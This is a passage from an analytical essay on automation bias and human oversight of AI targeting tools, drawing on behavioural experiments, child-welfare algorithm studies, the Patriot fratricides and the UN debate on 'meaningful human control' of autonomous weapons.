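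An accurate aid can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because if a detector is right 99 times in 100, an officer who checks every result will make 99 unnecessary checks for each mistake found, and will probably be tired by the time it comes.

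Fear of blame can make operators more or less likely to follow an AI recommendation. Experiments have found that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias, but the effect in a real office depends on which mistakes its managers punish. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction. An officer might therefore expect more trouble for hitting a farmer than for letting a truck escape, and refuse doubtful targets. In a headquarters that counts strikes per day, the officer might expect more trouble for letting the truck escape, and approve them.

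The interface matters partly because it affects how hard it is to disagree with a recommendation. In the child-welfare office that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores but not to follow them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews experiments showing that on-screen explanations can lead people to trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. It also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

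### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on a military task, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 civilian adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

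After each answer, most participants received advice and could then change their response. The researchers told some that the advice came from an AI algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst. They also described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers then counted how often participants switched.

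Participants switched their answers 23% of the time overall, and with AI advice the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this with an index that combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with moderate scores, and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

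If the curve is right, a one-hour briefing on AI could lead an officer to trust it more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. But switching answers does not always show automation bias, because a person may switch from a wrong answer to a right one. There is also little data for the top of the scale, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible. Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points. An officer is likewise most likely to rely on the detector's box when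 the image is poor, but the detector is working from the same poor image.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that civilians were a fair substitute for the low-ranking personnel who identify aircraft, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Kahn and colleagues later tested this by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course took part for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

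| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched on AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched on human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as civilians. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but a similar gap.) Cadets also considered how much testing the adviser had undergone, which made almost no difference to civilians. It hardly mattered to cadets whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

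Kahn and colleagues concluded that cadets' trust in algorithms is better calibrated than civilians', and suggested that military education may be the reason, though they said they could not prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The cadets were much better at the task, so they had less need of advice, and more of them studied science or engineering. The civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is fair for the identification itself but less convincing for people's willingness to take a machine's advice.

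The word "calibrated" is also a problem. The label describing the adviser's testing had no connection with whether the advice was right, so cadets who gave more weight to the well-tested adviser were trusting a label. In real operations, a label about testing would usually be informative. The finding is still useful for the principle that AI should be "reliable", because it suggests that people with military training will use test results if they see them on the screen.

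### Advice that matches a prejudice

An operator can accept a reasonable share of recommendations and still accept the wrong ones. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call one version of this selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice only when it matches what they already believe.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, people had to make a decision about a teacher. They saw a prediction of the teacher's performance, from an algorithm or a human expert, together with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, repeated this and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively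 stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from the algorithm and the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch officials acutely aware of algorithmic discrimination, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought this awareness explained the result. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from the effect of being a civil servant.

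Green cites several studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which suggests that the problem exists outside experiments. A targeting cell could do something similar unintentionally. Officers might approve a box around a truck in a village they consider hostile, but look again at an identical box in a friendly town. The unit's overall refusal rate would look acceptable, and only a comparison by place would reveal the pattern. Nobody may think to make that comparison, because the principles on bias mostly address the software.

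### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records on everyone involved. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

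The county later found that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The tool influenced decisions. The county kept investigating about 45% of reports, but the investigation rate for those that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Workers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen and a modestly lower 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families they investigated may have needed a visit for reasons outside the score.

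Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators' later findings supported these choices, as they opened cases for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

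De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons why the workers caught so many of the tool's errors. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and they had time to check. The researchers left open whether workers hired after the launch would do as well. The same question arises for an officer whose whole career has involved software like Maven.

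A newer study of a similar tool, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), provides stronger evidence because it was a randomised trial. Child-protection teams in another American county saw risk scores for a randomly selected group of reported families but not for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 cases and about 170 workers. The teams had a few minutes per report, consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available, and could disregard it.

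Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the tool, even though the teams investigated no more families overall and, surprisingly, no more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The tool seems to have helped by redirecting workers' attention, and measuring how often they agreed with it would not have shown that benefit.

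By contrast, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to research cited by Green. This may be because the call workers had a conversation and a file that the software had not fully used, while the police officers comparing two faces had much the same pictures as the machine. An officer with only a yellow box and an old image is closer to the London police than to the call workers. Headquarters can change that by providing a second source of information, which individual care cannot replace.

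### A thousand recommendations

A conscientious operator can make the results worse, at least by one measure. Suppose the software identifies 1,000 vehicles as military trucks and recommends striking them, but 100 are civilian. With no operator, or with one who accepts every recommendation, there are 100 errors.

Adding an operator who catches half of the 100 mistakes but also overrules 8% of the 900 correct recommendations would raise total errors from 100 to 122. Fifty of the original mistakes would get through, and the operator would make 72 new ones by letting military trucks go.

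This operator would reduce total errors only by overruling fewer than 50, or about 5.6%, of the correct recommendations. That limit falls as the software improves. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and the operator still caught half, they would have to overrule fewer than about one in 200 correct recommendations to reduce errors. If they still overruled 8%, errors would rise from 10 to 84. Ministries that buy better detectors therefore also need better operators, or at least operators who overrule less often.

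A simple error count gives killing a farmer the same weight as letting a military truck escape, though few people would consider them equally bad. The next table therefore counts each civilian vehicle struck as ten times worse than each military truck missed.

| Operator | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overruled | Civilian vehicles struck | Military trucks missed | Total errors | Weighted harm |
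|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tired, rarely intervenes | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 99 | 909 |
| The operator in the example | 50% | 8% | 50 | 72 | 122 | 572 |
| Has a second source to check | 80% | 3% | 20 | 27 | 47 | 227 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 500 | 950 |

The tired operator makes fewer total errors than the operator in the example but does much more weighted harm. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but the operator in the example does less harm than the software alone whenever striking a civilian vehicle is more than 1.44 times as bad as missing a truck (72 divided by 50).

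The same figures lead to the opposite conclusion in a different job. Suppose a child-protection tool recommends 1,000 investigations, of which 100 are unnecessary. An operator with the same habits would spare 50 families a needless visit but leave 72 children in danger. If missing a child is ten times worse than making a needless visit, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 100 needless visits to 770. Whether to encourage people to overrule software depends on how much harm they do when they are wrong. A principle that calls for "appropriate" judgment in every use of AI doesn't specify how much worse one error is than another, so someone with the authority to choose that ratio has to set it.

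In the example, the operator's overrides halved the number of civilian vehicles struck, even though 72 of the 122 overrides (59%) were wrong. An auditor who looked only at the overrides could easily and mistakenly conclude that the operator has poor judgment and should intervene less.

### Green's objection to the human in the loop

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks many policies on human oversight do more harm than good. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by machine, some insist that staff keep their discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

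Green concludes from the evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice, as the London police did. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. Green therefore doubts that giving people more freedom to override, clearer explanations or warnings against over-reliance would fix the problem.

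If overseers cannot catch a tool's errors, requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. It also shifts blame for the result to the person who clicked "approve", even though agency leaders chose the tool, the workload and the time allowed.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court, which allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it needs a better safeguard than the discretion of the judge it has influenced.

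Much of this applies to military targeting. Officials often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person approves every strike, but that person may not be able to tell when the system has marked the wrong target. If a strike goes wrong, an investigator will find the approving officer's name more easily than the name of whoever decided how quickly officers had to approve strikes.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Agencies that lack this evidence should not use the tool. Green does not want to remove people and leave the machine in charge.

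The Allegheny study is an obvious counterexample to the claim that people can't catch errors, and Green mentions it as an exception. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) later reran an earlier analysis with corrected county data and confirmed that the workers also made less racially unequal decisions than the tool alone would have. Even if the county should have fixed the tool, as Green might answer, it had to handle calls in the meantime, and its workers were reducing the harm.

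Grimon and Mills have the best evidence against Green's general conclusion, since they measured injuries to children and not just agreement with a score. They also calculated that people using the tool would probably do better than the tool alone. They could not test this directly, because legal and practical constraints kept them from letting the algorithm decide for a real group of children. Their trial cannot show that oversight works elsewhere. In one sense it supports Green, because a trial of the tool and its users together is close to the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

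A more theoretical reply is that oversight can be useful even when most overrides are wrong. Green stresses that people are typically wrong when they depart from an algorithm. The operator in the example is too, but still prevents 50 strikes on civilian vehicles. The reply holds only where the errors people catch are much worse than the ones they add, which is likely for strikes and much less likely for bail.

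Others would say that human oversight also provides accountability. A person can be questioned, disciplined or prosecuted, and the law of war places its duties on people. This is a good reason to keep someone responsible, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the same person is a safeguard against error. Official statements tend to conflate the two roles.

Green seems right that a ministry should have to show that its operators catch mistakes before it cites them as a safeguard, but too pessimistic about whether any operators can. Green's proposed remedy is harder to apply to defence, because a ministry can't put a classified targeting tool to public approval. A legislative committee or a security-cleared auditor would have to stand in for the public.

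### From volunteers to trained crews

Kahn and colleagues describe the behavioural evidence on automation bias in armed forces as limited, and the cadets they studied had yet to command troops. Some findings from civilians are probably safer to apply to a targeting cell than others.

The exact switching rates are the least likely to carry over. Civilians learned to recognise the aircraft minutes before the test, while a trained analyst may have looked at drone footage for years. The cadets' results show that better performance and lower switching go together. The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance is also uncertain for crews, because it is based on general knowledge of AI. Someone who has used one detector for six months may know that it confuses tankers with buses without knowing anything about programming.

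Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the danger. The advice in the aircraft task was right or wrong at random, so errors were frequent. Fielded software should be wrong much less often, and consistently accurate aids seem to produce more automation bias. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so we can learn little from it about decisions in the ninth hour of a shift. Wrong answers also killed nobody, and it is hard to say whether deadly stakes would make officers more or less likely to rely on the software. An officer might check a recommendation more carefully for fear of killing civilians, or accept it for fear of losing troops under fire.

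Participants in the surveys also worked alone and could change their answers freely. Military operators work in a hierarchy, where a junior analyst who doubts a detection may have to contradict a colonel. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved fairness more when larger teams used it, but those teams were made up of social workers with similar jobs sitting round a table. Their result may apply to a group of analysts but not to a chain of command.

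Orders can matter far more than an operator's psychology. An operator instructed to treat the software's match as confirmation is not showing automation bias by doing so. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers using Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders made the important choice, and an experiment on individual officers would not have detected it.

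The least tested question is how wartime stress affects senior decision-makers. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (*International Affairs*), Johnson (2025) argues that decision-support systems speed up operations and can weaken commanders' sense of themselves as moral agents. Commanders may over-rely on the output or start to treat the software as a person. Johnson recommends compulsory ways to override the system, training for specific situations, and methods to match commanders' trust to the system's performance. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its claim about over-reliance agrees with the laboratory work, but a survey that asks people to identify aircraft could not confirm its claim about moral agency.

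## What the debate on meaningful human control shows

Diplomats have also debated whether a commander decides or merely approves. At the UN in Geneva, they have spent more than a decade discussing how much a person must understand and do for the use of a weapon to count as under human control. They have tried several phrases but have never agreed on a threshold. Air-defence crews have worked with partly automatic weapons for over forty years, and their habits amounted to a standard long before anyone tried to write one down.

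### A phrase and its rivals

In April 2013 Article 36, a small British campaign group, asked the UK government to commit itself to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group based the phrase on two claims that few people dispute. The first is that machines should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control.

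The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that person, who might be our officer at the end of a long shift. In 2016 the group named four things control needs: predictable and reliable technology that people can inspect, accurate information for the user, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone who must answer for the result. An engineer could turn each into a requirement, though the group gave no numbers.

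The phrase reached the UN through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. The members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). In 2017 the meetings became a formal Group of Governmental Experts (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By 2019 the members had agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because an investigator can hold someone responsible for a strike that nobody controlled.

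The US Defense Department had its own formula before the campaigners did, in Directive 3000.09, which it published in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because an officer can use judgment in launching a missile that nobody can steer or recall afterwards.

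Other parts of the directive are firmer. Operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions on and off, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions. The 2023 revision also requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the department's five AI principles. The principles therefore appear in a binding instruction for weapons, whereas the 2021 memo on Responsible AI was not binding.

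In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), UK ministers promised "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". They used the campaigners' phrase but explained it with a looser one. In their account, involvement happens wherever authorised and qualified people exercise judgement "to influence, direct or limit" a system, including people who never deploy it. An official who approved the truck detector's test plan two years ago would therefore count as part of the human involvement in tonight's strike.

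| Formula | Who uses it | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36, the ICRC | Real, informed influence over the use of force | How much knowledge and time are enough |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that let people exercise judgment | Which level suits which weapon |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | UK government | Qualified people shaping the system at many points | Whether any of those points comes just before a strike |
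| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | UN drafts up to 2026 | Both judgment and control | What the context permits, and who decides |
| "Control and human judgment" | UN expert group's report, September 2026 | Control, with a person's judgment about effects | How direct the control has to be |

### The word "selected"

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attack.

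A drone that strikes any truck it recognises in an area needs the senior review, but one that gives an officer ten seconds to approve each strike does not. If the officer accepts every recommendation, both drones will hit the same trucks and kill the same people, including farmers.

The definitions were in dispute in July 2026, as the Pentagon pressed to put AI into more weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that they should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The hardest word to update may be "selected". When software reduces 10,000 vehicles to a list of 119 and an officer taps one of them, both have done some selecting, but only the officer's tap counts as selection under the directive.

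### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which control over an action depends partly on whether the action responds to reasons. Their account covers the machine together with the people and institutions around it, and sets two conditions for control.

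The first is tracking, which means that what the system does must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For the officer approving strikes on trucks, the reason to strike is that a vehicle is military, and the reason not to is that a farmer may be driving it. The detector responds to shape, so an old army truck that a farmer has bought gets the same yellow box as one full of ammunition. The detector alone doesn't track the reason that matters. The officer can restore tracking by noticing something the detector ignores, such as crates of vegetables or children at the roadside.

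A trainer could test tracking in an exercise by changing one morally relevant fact in the footage and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the officer approves the strike just as quickly when children are present, tracking has failed, even though a person made the decision.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The log of the strike carries the officer's name, but the officer doesn't know that five out of six boxes over a city are wrong. The tester who measured that error rate never heard that anyone was using the detector over a city. The commander who set the pace may know neither fact. So tracing fails as well, although the record of who pressed what is complete. Putting the tester's figure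 on the officer's screen would do much to fix this.

On this account, having a person involved at the moment of firing is neither enough for meaningful control nor always necessary. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed might meet both conditions without anyone firing it. The account is useful because it directs attention to what people know and can change. But it gives no threshold either, and it depends on agreement about which moral reasons are relevant. A system that followed an order to accept 20 civilian deaths per junior militant would track its commander's reasons very well. Critics of the order would have to argue that those were the wrong reasons, and the two conditions do not settle whether they were.

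### What air-defence crews were already doing

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by the international security scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, studies what standard of human control applies in practice in air defence, where automation is oldest. The report, which Drone Wars UK helped to publish, catalogues 28 air-defence systems and examines several disasters: an American cruiser's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot incidents of 2003, and the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020.

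Bode and Watts argued that decades of military practice had set a low standard for human control before diplomats defined any. As machines took over detection, tracking and classification, crews became supervisors who quickly approved the results, and armed forces came to treat this as normal human control. Bode and Watts thought a supervisor needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, know what else is happening in the area, and be able to question its output, but crews often lacked all three.

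Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that can identify and engage aircraft and missiles with or without its crew's approval. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's soldiers were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

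The inquiry found that the crew had kept to their rules of engagement. Most of what went wrong lay elsewhere.

| What the crew faced | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an incoming missile | Software criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have |
| No reply to the identification request | Probably a fault in the Tornado's equipment that its crew did not know about |
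| No wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Little practice with false alarms | Training that concentrated on generic threats |
| Permission to fire | Rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified |

The crew could have held their fire, and the inquiry thought that a wider picture would then have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test leads to a conclusion similar to the inquiry's. The software responded to the angle of the Tornado's descent but not to which missiles Iraq was likely to own, and nobody at the console knew how broad the criteria were.

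The next day, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, but nobody died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, batteries had been keeping their launchers on standby to prevent more accidents. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to keep open the decision whether to fire, but the software was set to fire automatically and launched the missiles.

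In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a war in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, suited this war badly, and it wanted operators to have more involvement and control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, warned that this would be hard because people are poor at watching an automatic system through long quiet hours and then taking over in seconds.

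The Patriot record supports Bode and Watts's account of what control had become inside a battery, but it is weaker evidence that the practice set a standard for everyone else. They chose disasters, and air-defence crews have worked many thousands of shifts without shooting anything down by mistake. Automation was not always at fault, either. In 1988 the American cruiser's computers correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, while members of the crew believed it was diving towards them.

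Operators can misread their displays even in air defence, which one could treat as a special case. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that older defensive weapons sit close to their users and react to simple targets, such as munitions in the sky, so operators are more likely to understand what might set them off. The battery that hit the Tornado had both advantages, but its crew still misread the symbol.

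The UN talks offer better support for the thesis. In September 2026 delegates discussed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, with a threat seconds away, nobody could intervene meaningfully. British ministers had also cited high-speed air defence as a case where more autonomy may be right. In both cases an existing practice limited what a new rule could require.

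### Why the wording stays vague

The control clause in the UN drafts changed repeatedly without becoming more precise. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited using autonomous weapons "without context-appropriate human control and judgement". The next winter the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, moved the idea from the section on existing law to the section on rules specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move matters because existing law already binds states, while a new rule binds only those that accept it.

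In the final week of talks in September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer came before "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach it to both nouns. Israel welcomed the change because the old order suggested continuous human control over a running system. The UK welcomed it because armed forces also control weapons through governance and technical limits. Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the old wording but said they could accept the new, Canada conditionally. Turkey accepted the report after stating, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to control "do not establish new legal standards" and do not mean constant direct control.

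Each government could therefore accept the clause under its own interpretation. Richard Matland thought ambiguity held coalitions together in this way. A clause that set a minimum number of seconds for the operator's review, or specified the information the operator must see, would have lost the support of several governments.

Vague wording also leaves the decision to others. Canada told the group that a person's judgment should determine how much control a situation needs, and whether that control is direct. At a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". States will leave much of this to their armed forces, which will leave it to whoever writes the software's default settings and whoever sets the firing mode on the day.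 By the time the question of control reaches a crew, they have a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2003, at least, the engineers who wrote the missile criteria had answered that question most fully, though they were probably not thinking about human control.

### The case for flexible wording

Diplomats who want flexible wording have reasons beyond convenience. The United States argues that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, which counts against any fixed number of seconds. Much of the law also relies on open standards. Courts, for example, have long judged drivers by what is reasonable, without a separate rule for every road. Singapore added that the law of war judges commanders by the effects they expect, so a rule that required certainty would be stricter than the law is for any other weapon.

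The British government refused to define autonomous weapons at all because it feared that campaigners would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also feared that a ban based on a system's potential would cover weapons "prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice", and argued that adversaries would exploit legal limits on others while ignoring those limits themselves. The practical argument for flexible wording is that it keeps Russia and the United States in the negotiations. A strict treaty without them would leave out some of the states most able to build the weapons.

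### The case for fixed rules

The ICRC wants rules that settle some questions before any crew faces them. Its delegate told the September session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but that people must be able to control its effects in a particular attack. The ICRC wants measures such as limits on the area and duration of an operation to be compulsory, but its delegate stressed that the draft set no thresholds for them. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional.

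The ICRC's fixed limits concern targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would reliably spare civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters a few hours later. Under this rule, the truck detector could target an army truck but not a farmer's pickup that fighters had borrowed. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that goes further and bans all weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control.

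A limit on targets has a great advantage over a duty of judgment because a designer can build it in and a tired crew cannot waive it. But it would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's software took the aircraft for a missile, and a missile is military by nature. A more relevant clause, which the ICRC asked delegates to keep, covers testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". A test in a sky full of friendly aircraft might have shown how broad the missile criteria were. The fixed rules that would help operators most may therefore be engineering rules, but campaigns for such rules get little attention.

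Flexible wording seems defensible to me only where someone must specify what it means before the crew's minute begins and sign that decision.

### Control across the system's life

Both camps can appeal to the idea that human control starts long before a weapon is fired. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argued that armed forces cannot secure human agency only at the "tail-end" of targeting. They identified twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns, which arise at stages from before development to review after use. Their argument extends the air-defence study. If the crew's role had shrunk to giving quick approval, restoring it also means changing earlier decisions.

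The UK and Israel also say that people exercise judgment through design, planning and activation, but they use this to argue against continuous control during an operation. The danger is that many early human decisions can appear, on paper, to make up for the absence of one at the end. Tracing offers some protection because it involves checking whether any of those people understood what the system would do when someone used it. Review after use also matters, and the Patriot case shows that it must be quick. The Tornado and F/A-18 accidents were ten days apart, and the precaution that batteries adopted in between played a part in the second.

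### What the talks had produced by the end of November 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as falling short of the progress the group had made but sufficient to start negotiations.

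The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, Peru's ambassador proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028, and seven countries wanted one a year earlier (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). On 21 November, the CCW review conference agreed to less. The expert group may spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an international instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia held that existing law was sufficient, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. The Swiss government called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

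The September report does contain an agreed description of the weapons, as combinations of weapons and technology capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not its designers' intentions. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thought this might include sensors and analytical software that merely feed a network containing an autonomous weapon, and doubted that the drafters meant it to.

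On the plainer reading, the description probably covers a Patriot battery that can fire by itself. It does not cover the officer with the yellow boxes, because tapping "approve" is a human intervention, however little the officer knows and however quickly they tap.

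## The Minab school strike traced back through the stages

The deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war in Iran hit a primary school in Minab, a city in the southeast of the country. The UN's description of autonomous weapons would not cover it, because people approved the strike. Secrecy normally hides how a target gets onto a list, but officials have told reporters enough about this strike that outsiders can follow most of the steps. Nearly all of those officials spoke anonymously.

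### A school beside a naval base

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign. The provincial governor said it happened at about 10.45 a.m., according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* puts the number of pupils present at about 260.

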